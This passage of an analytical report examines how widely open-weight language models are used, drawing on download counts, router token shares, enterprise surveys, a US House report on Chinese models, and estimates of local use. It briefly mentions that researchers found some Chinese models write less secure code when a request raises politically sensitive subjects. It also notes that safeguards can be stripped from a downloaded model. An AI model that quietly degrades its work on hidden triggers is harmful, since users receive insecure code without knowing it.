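In Friedman's sample, text generators had 17.6% of downloads. Embedding models and other models that compare or rank text had about 28%, image-to-text models 10.1% and speech recognition models 6.6%. Only one of the ten most downloaded models was a text generator, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

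Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median, or middle value, rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The mean can mislead here because a few huge models can raise it sharply with little effect on the median. For example, if nine people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and one downloads a model with 200 billion, the mean is about 20 billion and the median is 0.4 billion.

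Text generators matter most for the debate about open weights, because an embedding model cannot write a phishing email or give advice on a weapon. Even among text generators, about 75% of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB, which fits on many laptops. The large share of small models is consistent with many people using modest hardware, but it doesn't prove it, because automated tests also favour small models.

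Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with a score they call the relative adoption metric:

score = a model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score above 1 puts a model among the leaders of its class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.31 after 180 days, meaning it had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size. The download gap between small and large models is also narrower among popular models. Hugging Face's spring review, citing the same project, says a typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion. Small models dominate total downloads partly because developers release many more of them.

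### From downloads to people

Download counts are most useful for comparing similar models over the same period. Automated tests, repeated requests and hidden copies distort the counts for two 8-billion-parameter text generators in similar ways, so a large difference between them probably reflects a real difference in popularity. Lambert and Brand also find broadly the same trends in the other usage data they examined.

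The ratio of downloads to users varies from model to model. A model that appears in thousands of automated tests could have far fewer users than downloads, while one that a cloud company copies once and offers to millions of customers could have far more. Hugging Face reports 13 million users, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use models either, because some of those users may never have run one and people can download most public models without an account.

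Hugging Face knows more about downloaders than it publishes. It reported in its spring review that models are typically most used in the regions where they were developed, one of the few public findings about where users are. For an extra charge, organisations on its Enterprise Plus plan can get counts of unique downloaders and anonymised logs of each request for their own models. Similar figures for the whole Hub, by country and type of network, could help to separate homes from companies and data centres, but they would not show what people did with a model afterwards.

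Download counts are an especially poor measure of misuse. A person who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs to download it only once, and that download looks the same as millions of others.

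## How much use goes through hosting companies

Most people who have used an open-weight model have probably never downloaded one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all offer chatbots that run on company servers, and using them adds nothing to the Hub's download counts. Such apps can reach far more people than the Hub does. Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, ran on Meta's Llama models in May 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that a billion people used it each month. Hugging Face had 13 million users that year.

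Open weights give people who use a company's app little extra control, because the company runs the app and can replace the model. The replacement may even be closed. Alibaba, for example, has not released the weights of some of its largest Qwen models. An app's user numbers are therefore only a rough guide to how many people use open-weight models.

Routers provide clearer data because they count tokens the same way for open and closed models. OpenRouter publishes these counts, as does Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. Many of their customers are software developers who build products for other people, so one account may belong to a hobbyist or to the developer of an app with a million users.

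### About a third of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mainly between November 2024 and November 2025. The authors work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. For each request, they could see the time, the model, the company that ran it and the number of tokens, but not the text. They counted a model as open if its parameters were public.

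By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens. Over the year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% and those from other countries 13.7%, though the Chinese share came close to 30% in some weeks. Use rose when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher afterwards. The paper interprets this as a sign that customers were using the models for real work rather than just trying them out.

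Customers of hosting companies also tend to choose larger models than downloaders do. On OpenRouter, open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during the year to medium and large ones, while models below 1 billion parameters dominate downloads from the Hub. This is consistent with small models being easy to run without help and very large ones usually needing a host.

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue looked at the money as well, in "The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy" (2025). From May to September 2025, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue, which left open models with 20% and 4%. Dividing a group's share of revenue by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the average, so the two groups compare as follows:

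(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6

Tokens from closed models cost about six times as much as tokens from open ones. Nagle and Yue found that customers often chose a closed model even when a cheaper open one did better on tests. They suggest this is because switching is costly, customers are loyal to familiar brands, and many don't know how good the alternatives are. Some customers may also have chosen closed models for advantages the tests didn't measure, such as fewer failures on long tasks.

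Aubakirova and colleagues likewise found that price explained little. When they compared models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheap models were often weaker, so the comparison could not show what customers would do if a cheap model became nearly as good as an expensive one.

Nagle and Yue caution that OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of the world's spending on inference. Its customers could be very different from everyone else's.

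### Roleplay and programming

Roleplay, in which a person and a model act out characters or tell a story together, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens in the 2025 study. Programming came second. Aubakirova and colleagues think roleplayers like open models because these models often have fewer content filters and are easier to adapt to a character. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were about role-playing games, and about 15% were adult content.

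Closed models accounted for about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025, but only about 42% by the autumn. Among open-weight models, roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models, while programming made up 40% to 60% of the use of Qwen's.

The researchers could not read the prompts, so these figures depend on an automatic classifier. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google service that sorts text by topic. The service returned one or more labels, such as "Roleplaying Games", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenRouter discarded labels that scored below 0.5, and the researchers grouped the rest into broad categories. The data begin in May 2025.

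The sample did not represent all customers. Aubakirova and colleagues included only those who had agreed to share their prompts in return for a discount. Hobbyists probably accept that offer more readily than companies with confidential data, which would make roleplay look more common than it was. They also excluded prompts that fitted no category from most of their analyses, which raises the percentages for the other categories. Roleplay was clearly a major use of open-weight models in 2025, but the 52% figure deserves little weight.

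### Open-weight models take the lead in 2026

On OpenRouter, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

The open-weight share rose similarly on Vercel's AI Gateway, but from a lower start. The gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens across hundreds of models, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models had 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts their share at 36% in July.

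*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 56% for August, with a one-day record of 62% on 22 August. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the share above 70%.

| Period | Router | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | about 20% | about 4% |
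| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | – |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| Reported in October 2026 | Vercel | over 70% | – |
| Late November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | just over a quarter |

Use of closed models grew, but most of the growth on OpenRouter went to open-weight models. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week in the table and 250 trillion in the last. Weekly use of closed models therefore rose from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, a fifteenfold increase, while use of open-weight models rose from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion.

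### Why most of the money goes elsewhere

In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but just under 4% of the spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending. On average, an Anthropic token therefore cost about 14 times as much as an open-weight one.

By July the ratio had fallen to about nine, because customers had started using more expensive open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 brought in more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel attributes all of that month's growth in open-weight spending to them. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that in August the average token from a closed model, across all developers, cost 7.8 times as much as the average token from an open one.

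Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, so these figures don't reflect private discounts. A low price per token can also be misleading if the cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts to finish the same job.

Anthropic kept its lead in the work where mistakes do the most harm. In June it received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, office automation and app generation. Many customers seem to send large amounts of routine text to a cheap open-weight model and pay for a closed one when they need better results.

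Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 4% in mid-2025 to just over a quarter in late 2026. Mozilla's figure of 4%, which supports the view that closed developers keep nearly all the income, is therefore out of date for OpenRouter.

### Tokens are a poor measure of users

Much of the growth comes from AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. At each step, an agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of text and adds 1,000 at each of 100 steps, the finished text has 110,000 tokens. But the model processes almost 6 million tokens in total, and the router counts them all. Hosts charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, so this repetition costs less than the token count suggests.

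OpenRouter identifies agents by the usage patterns of each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. It scores each key from 0 to 1 using seven signals, including the time between requests and how often the model uses tools. In November 2026, keys that scored 0.5 or higher accounted for 21% of OpenRouter's requests and 79% of its tokens, up from 19% of tokens in December 2025. In October, their average request had 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a key whose usage resembled a person's.

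Agentic use also became cheaper per token than human use. In early January, users paid $1.00 per million tokens on agentic keys and $0.82 on human ones. By November, they paid $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human ones. Cheaper models and lower prices for repeated text probably both contributed.

These figures suggest that the 2025 finding about roleplay is out of date. Even if every token from the other keys had gone to roleplay with open-weight models, roleplay would have made up 21% of all tokens in November, or less than 30% of open-weight tokens. This assumes that roleplay apps rarely behave like agents. The number of people who roleplay may not have fallen, since a chat uses far fewer tokens than a coding agent.

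Ranking models by number of customers gives a very different result from ranking them by tokens. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* ranks models by how many teams used them between mid-August and mid-November 2026. Nine of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though open-weight models accounted for most of the gateway's tokens during at least part of that period. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. A minority of heavy users could account for much of the open-weight traffic, but some of the difference may arise because teams spread their use over many open models, so none reaches the top ten.

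### Whom the routers miss

People use routers to compare models, switch between them or pay for several through one account. They are more likely than most customers to try a cheap new model, so router figures probably overstate how much of all AI use is open-weight. The figures leave out the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT and the companies that buy directly from a closed developer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated how American businesses buy AI. Large companies may also use a different gateway, such as the one Databricks runs for thousands of enterprises.

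Router data also leaves out a great deal of open-weight use, including conversations in DeepSeek's own app and requests from customers who buy directly from a host. Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla owns, objects that the data misses small models that people run privately. Someone who sorts documents with a small model on an office computer, for example, sends nothing to OpenRouter. This is a serious objection to using router data to measure how popular small models are or how many people use open-weight models.

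A router's open-weight share does not measure how much open-weight use is hosted. A figure of 78% means only that open-weight models had 78% of the traffic on one router.

The volume at individual hosts is more informative. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which specialises in running open-weight models, said in autumn 2026 that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day through customers' customised models. That is more than OpenRouter's total traffic, which averaged about 36 trillion tokens a day in late November. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion a day.

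Hosting companies very probably process more tokens than home computers do. Suppose a home computer processes 2,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, and its owner keeps it busy for an hour a day. That comes to 7.2 million tokens a day. More than 5 million such owners would be needed to equal Fireworks' traffic to customised models alone, and Fireworks is only one host. This rough calculation leaves out companies' own servers, which could handle a large volume without anyone outside knowing.

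The customers in Fireworks' figure had adapted their models before paying a host to run them, so they were not simply renting a finished product. Adapting the models gave them control over the models' behaviour, but they still depended on the host.

### How concentrated are the hosts?

The number of hosts is growing. OpenRouter had 78 inference providers at the start of its 2026 study and 131 at the end.

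The hosting market can be concentrated even if it has many companies, because most of them may have very little traffic. Lambert follows three specialists, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, and calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably also run large amounts of open-weight inference, but Lambert has not seen either company report it separately from its other AI services. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate the hosts' market shares or a concentration index like the one for downloads.

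Vercel's monthly shares give some indication of who runs the models. Vercel classified tokens by provider and counted only four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It did not count open-weight models from other developers or, apparently, DeepSeek models running on another company's servers. Vercel calls the method conservative. The 29% of tokens in June therefore went to the models' own developers, and DeepSeek alone received 22.6%.

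Although anyone may host DeepSeek's models, many customers still send their text to DeepSeek. Low prices are a likely reason. In July, DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. These customers could move to another host if DeepSeek raised its prices or refused to serve them, but until they do, DeepSeek has the same power over them as a closed developer would.

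Use of open-weight models may be becoming more concentrated among a few makers. In late 2025 Aubakirova and colleagues described a market that had become less concentrated, with no single model holding more than a quarter of open-weight tokens. But in the week to 7 December 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens, six times as many as the next model, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. That was 28% fewer than in the week before, which implies about 108 trillion in the last week of November, or more than half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter.

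A few very large customers could account for much of that total. The weekly figures are also volatile, and use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% in the same week. But on this evidence, critics who expect a few model makers to dominate have a stronger case than they had in 2025.

### How easily customers switch

Router customers often change models, which can take one line of code. Vercel examined thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Google's share of Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter.

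A leading maker can therefore lose its position quickly, which limits how it can use its power. But router customers have already set up their software to make switching easy. Nagle and Yue suggest that a company that has built its product around one developer's API may have to rewrite and retest it. Some users are also unusually loyal to a model that suits their work. Aubakirova and colleagues report that about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a far higher share than among those who started later.

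Customised models can be harder to move. A customer who trained an adapter through one host can move it to another only if the first host lets the customer download it and the second can load it.

Sometimes customers have to switch. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a United States export-control order covering the model took effect, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July. Vercel found that daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams using the model that month were new to it. No customer could keep Fable 5 running during the suspension, because only Anthropic could authorise its use. If its parameters had been public, customers could have moved to a host outside the order's reach or, if they could get enough hardware, run a copy themselves.

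## What companies do with open-weight models

Published figures for business use of open-weight models range from 11% to 79%. The lower figure is an estimate of open models' share of what large American companies spent on language models in late 2025. The higher is the share of developers in a 2026 survey who used at least one open model. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

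Researchers can measure companies' use of open models by counting the companies that use them or by measuring the share of work run on them. If a company runs nine tasks on closed models and one on an open model, the first method counts it the same as a company that uses only open models, while the second counts only a tenth of its work. If all companies had the same amount of work, and 79% of them ran 14% of it on open models, those models would handle 0.79 × 14%, or about 11%, of the total.

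Heavy users of AI are especially likely to use at least one open model, because they use so many different models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites a finding from Vercel that teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while teams making more than 10 million used 35.

### What the surveys counted

The consulting firm McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries around the start of 2025. According to McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, 63% said their organisations used an open-source AI model, compared with 72% in the technology industry alone. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were among the most popular, so "open source" here means open weights.

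SlashData, a firm that studies software developers, worked with Mozilla in May 2026 to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the 79% describes developers who already build with AI models, and several of them may work for the same company.

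*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports an even higher figure from Mozilla's research, that 89% of firms use at least one open-source AI component. A component can be a software library, so a firm could be counted without running an open model.

The low figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that asks companies how they divide their AI work among models and gives more weight to larger applications. Menlo Ventures (2025) put the share going to open models at 13% in mid-2025, down from 19% in late 2024. Menlo's annual report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put it at 11% by the end of the year.

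| Source | People surveyed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers, around January 2025 | Organisations using any open model | 63% |
| Menlo Ventures | 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups, mid-2025 | Open models' share of AI workloads | 13% |
| Tully and colleagues | 495 decision-makers at US enterprises, November 2025 | Open models' approximate share of spending | 11% |
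| SlashData | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications, May 2026 | Developers using any open model | 79% |

### Large companies preferred closed models in 2025

The fall from 13% to 11% may not be real. Menlo's mid-2025 figure measures how much work companies gave to each model, while the later one approximates how much they spent. Open models are cheaper, so their share of spending would be lower even if their share of the work had stayed the same. The earlier survey also included startups with at least $5 million in venture funding, and the later one covered only US enterprises.

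The drop from 19% to 13% is larger, and Menlo Ventures gives plausible reasons for it. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users when it came out in April 2025. Many of the strongest new open models were Chinese, and large companies were reluctant to use Chinese developers' APIs. Menlo judged that open models were nine to twelve months behind the best closed ones. One respondent tried Llama and DeepSeek but ended up running everything on closed models because the open ones could not keep up.

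Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its surveys rank as the leading supplier to large companies, and in OpenRouter, where open models do well. It discloses both investments, but outsiders cannot check how it weighted the survey answers, so a change of two or three points in its results deserves little trust.

Companies may also have used open models more, even though the models' share shrank. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs grew from $3.5 billion in 2024 to $12.5 billion in 2025. Applying its open shares to those totals gives about $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion, which suggests that use of open models could have doubled. The calculation is rough, since the 19% may be a share of work rather than spending. An increase would fit McKinsey's finding that 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years.

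A survey by the venture capital firm a16z also found a weak leaning towards closed models among large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) covers 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had revenue of at least $500 million a year. More than a third preferred closed models, and that preference had grown steadily since March 2024, but nearly two-thirds either had no preference or preferred open models.

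The executives who preferred closed models gave three main reasons: how fast the models were improving, a shortage of in-house AI specialists, and data security. The last reason surprised a16z. Privacy is usually an argument for open weights, and 28% of developers who chose open models cited it in Mozilla's research. But a company with few specialists might reasonably trust a large AI developer to secure a server better than it could. About 80% of the executives were comfortable using models hosted directly by their developers, up from about 40% in March 2024.

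Wang and colleagues also found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning and toward writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models, while startups often deployed fine-tuned open models. A company that does not want to change a model has one less reason to need its parameters. a16z has invested in both OpenAI and OpenRouter. Its sample was also not random and may include too many companies that are unusually advanced in their use of AI.

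### Why routers show a different trend

Timing only partly explains why the gateway data differ from the Menlo and a16z surveys. Open models took the lead on OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway during 2026, after Menlo and a16z had finished their surveys. But open-weight models already had about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and their share was rising there while Menlo's estimate was falling.

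Chinese models account for about 12 of the roughly 16 percentage points in this gap. In the year to November 2025, they averaged 13.0% of OpenRouter's tokens, and open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%. Among the large companies that Tully and colleagues studied, Chinese models had about 1% of use and other open-weight models had about 10%. The comparison is imperfect because one source measures tokens and the other approximates spending, but the difference is large. Startups and independent developers were adopting DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi while large American companies mostly avoided them.

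Large companies also change suppliers slowly. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, which included startups, only 11% of respondents had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. By contrast, most of Vercel's heavier users noticeably changed their mix of models between June and July 2026.

The falling survey shares and the rising router shares are compatible because they cover different customers and the surveys ended before the steepest part of the rise. If Menlo repeated its survey now, it would probably find more than 11%, because some large companies have since put open models into production. But only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had done so by June 2026, so the share among large companies is probably still far below the 78% on OpenRouter.

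### From trying a model to relying on it

Developers are less likely to use an open model in production, meaning in a finished product or service, than a closed one. In SlashData's survey, 51% of developers who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. More of the surveyed developers used open models than closed ones, so the gap is smaller across the whole survey. Multiplying each rate by the share of developers who used that kind of model gives about 40% with an open model in production and 45% with a closed one.

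The gap is widest at large companies. Among the 954 professional developers in the sample, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. The rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. The 73% and 57% are shares of developers at large companies who already use that kind of model, though Shrivastava describes them as the shares of large enterprises that have adopted each kind of AI.

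Mozilla's table of results from the same survey lists the difficulties that 1,411 developers reported with open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
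| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Integration with existing systems | 18% |
| Documentation and learning resources | 17% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

The problems developers report vary by region, and no single one dominates. In South Asia, 39% of developers were worried about security and compliance, compared with 18% in Greater China. In North America, 21% reported no major difficulty, compared with 5% in South Asia.

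SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the barrier, large companies would do much better than small ones with open models, as they do with closed models. It concludes that everyone lacks good tools for hosting, updating and managing open models. Mozilla also blames "tooling, not budget". The developers' complaints partly support this, since maintenance and deployment rank well above poor performance. Developers who had stopped using open models most often blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

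But cost is the most common complaint, and there is another possible explanation for the flat line across company sizes. In a16z's survey, 65% of large companies preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, because they trusted them, the products fit their existing systems, and the purchase was simpler. These preferences would make large companies more likely to choose closed models even if the tools for open models were excellent.

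Companies may be much more likely to get AI projects into production with outside help. According to Shrivastava, Mozilla reports that projects reach production 67% of the time with support from an established technology vendor and 33% of the time when a company builds them entirely in-house. These figures cover AI projects in general, not just those using open-weight models. Companies may also keep their hardest projects in-house, so the whole difference can't be attributed to vendor support.

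### How many companies run the models themselves

There seems to be no reliable count of companies that self-host open-weight models. The complaints about deployment suggest that a fair number have tried, but a complaint about computing costs could equally come from someone who pays a hosting company.

Constellation Research hypothesises that large companies will adopt open models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a hosting company can manage the chips, scaling and reliability. The business of specialist hosts such as Fireworks supports this. More than 95% of Fireworks' traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, which those customers can use without running any servers.

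The payments company Stripe runs open models itself, using the inference engine vLLM to handle 50 million requests a day. Carey reports that Stripe cut its inference costs by 73%, and he attributes this to moving to open models. However, he also says that Stripe now needs only a third of the graphics chips it used before, so it was probably already running models itself. In that case, much of the saving came from more efficient software.

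Airbnb's arrangement is harder to classify. Its customised Qwen models run on a US-based service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This is self-hosting if Airbnb rents servers and installs the models itself. If the provider runs the models, it is hosted use, and the provider could read customers' conversations.

Many other companies use open-weight models without choosing them. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% the year before. The seller decides which model the application uses and doesn't always tell the buyer.

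### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report warning that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, AI developers and academics.

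The evidence from the three companies is unusually specific:

- Airbnb uses one Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
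- Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, by retraining a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures can miss much of the use of these models. This is also a problem for Menlo's estimates, because Menlo checks its survey answers against companies' published finances.

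The evidence is much weaker on how common such use is. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and seem to have picked ones whose use was at least partly public. Tully and colleagues had already named Airbnb and Cursor as users of Qwen in 2025, and the committees' letter to DoorDash cited a social media post by its founder Andy Fang. According to Bot Mutiny, the report also cites a 41% Chinese share of downloads from the leading website for open models, but that share is worldwide and is weak evidence about American companies.

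The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that AI will be harder to deal with, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's Composer 2 supports their argument that such models are hard to trace.

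DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison less well on cost. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. $5,000 is also a tiny sum for a company of its size, so using 25 model families doesn't mean it relies heavily on any of them. A telephone company has to send someone to take equipment off a mast, whereas a software company can often change a model by editing a few lines of code and testing the result.

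Companies may still come to depend on Chinese developers for better versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. According to IANS, the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. They still worry about other risks, including hidden flaws in the models' behaviour. For example, independent researchers found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive subjects.

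The report's twelve recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and systematic testing of Chinese ones. The report would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. It also calls for a standard for recording a model's origin and for an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

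The proposal for American models addresses the companies' reasons for choosing Chinese ones, which were price, performance and the freedom to customise. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the committees looked at whether American organisations had to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If so, a ban alone would raise companies' costs without giving them an equivalent model.

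None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. Months earlier, Chinese industry experts had called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

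The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure than a ban. Companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) presents the plan as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Companies could disclose the models they chose themselves, but they would need something like the bill of materials to know which models were in the software they bought.

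## People who run models on their own computers

Probably between 5 and 30 million people deliberately run a language model on their own computer in a typical month, and the lower half of that range is more likely. Nobody has counted them, so this estimate starts from one company's user figure and adjusts it using weak evidence about rival programs. By comparison, a billion people a month were using Meta AI in May 2025.

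The estimate leaves out people who run a small model without choosing to. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, calls it "highly probable" that small models are common in tasks like on-device translation. Someone who translates a web page this way gains some privacy but may not know they are running a model.

### Counting users program by program

The best-known figure comes from Ollama, which announced in July 2026 that it was serving 8.9 million developers (Ollama, 2026). The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* reports that this is a monthly figure, double January's, and that Ollama adds close to a million installs a week.

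Install counts are a poor guide to user growth. Between January and July, Ollama gained about 4.5 million monthly users, or roughly 170,000 a week. If installs averaged anywhere near their July rate, most did not add a lasting user. Some people install it on a second machine, some try it once, and some installs probably come from automated tests. Tomasz Tunguz, whose firm Theory Ventures led Ollama's latest funding round, wrote that the number of developers was growing by nearly a million a week. At that rate, Ollama would have gained about 26 million users since January, rather than 4.5 million.

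Vucense's much larger figure for Ollama, 52 million downloads a month in early 2026, deserves little trust. Vucense reports that this was up from 100,000 in the first quarter of 2023, but Ollama first came out in July 2023, according to Observatoire IA Formation.

The 8.9 million figure is also uncertain because Ollama does not explain in its announcement how it identifies a developer. A person with a laptop and an office server might count twice, and ten colleagues who share a server might count once. Ollama also sells access to models on its own cloud, where token usage has more than doubled each month on average. Someone who uses only that service is a hosted user, even though they have the same program on their computer.

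Ollama also reports that 85% of the Fortune 500 use it, but that figure may include companies where only one employee does. Tunguz gives more substantial examples, including a power plant in Finland that monitors electricity loads and a finance office that checks its accounts, though as an investor he has reason to pick impressive ones.

Users of the other two main programs are harder to count. LM Studio is a free desktop app that searches the Hugging Face Hub and shows which models will fit the user's graphics card. Brethof AI's *LM Studio desktop app review* found that the app needs no account, and its developer promises in the privacy policy not to collect telemetry (automatic reports on how people use a program). The app still contacts the internet for update checks, model searches and downloads, so the developer could make a rough estimate of active installs. As with Ollama, using the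 app no longer guarantees that a model is running locally, because LM Studio (2026) introduced an agent called Bionic that can switch between models on the user's machine and larger ones in the cloud.

According to its website, llama.cpp also has no telemetry. The site lists 123,500 stars for the project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but a star only means that someone bookmarked the project. Ollama also relies on llama.cpp, so adding the two programs' users together would count many people twice.

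One rough way to allow for the other programs is to see how often enthusiasts mention them. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026) counted 26 mentions of llama.cpp, 18 of Ollama and 17 of LM Studio on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. If users divided in the same way and each used only one program, Ollama's 8.9 million would imply about 30 million across all three:

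8.9 million × (26 + 18 + 17) ÷ 18 ≈ 30 million

This estimate is almost certainly too high, because forum enthusiasts are more likely than beginners to use llama.cpp directly and many people use more than one program. At the other extreme, if half of Ollama's users used only its cloud and hardly anyone used a rival program, the total would be about 4.5 million.

### Why developer surveys do not settle the question

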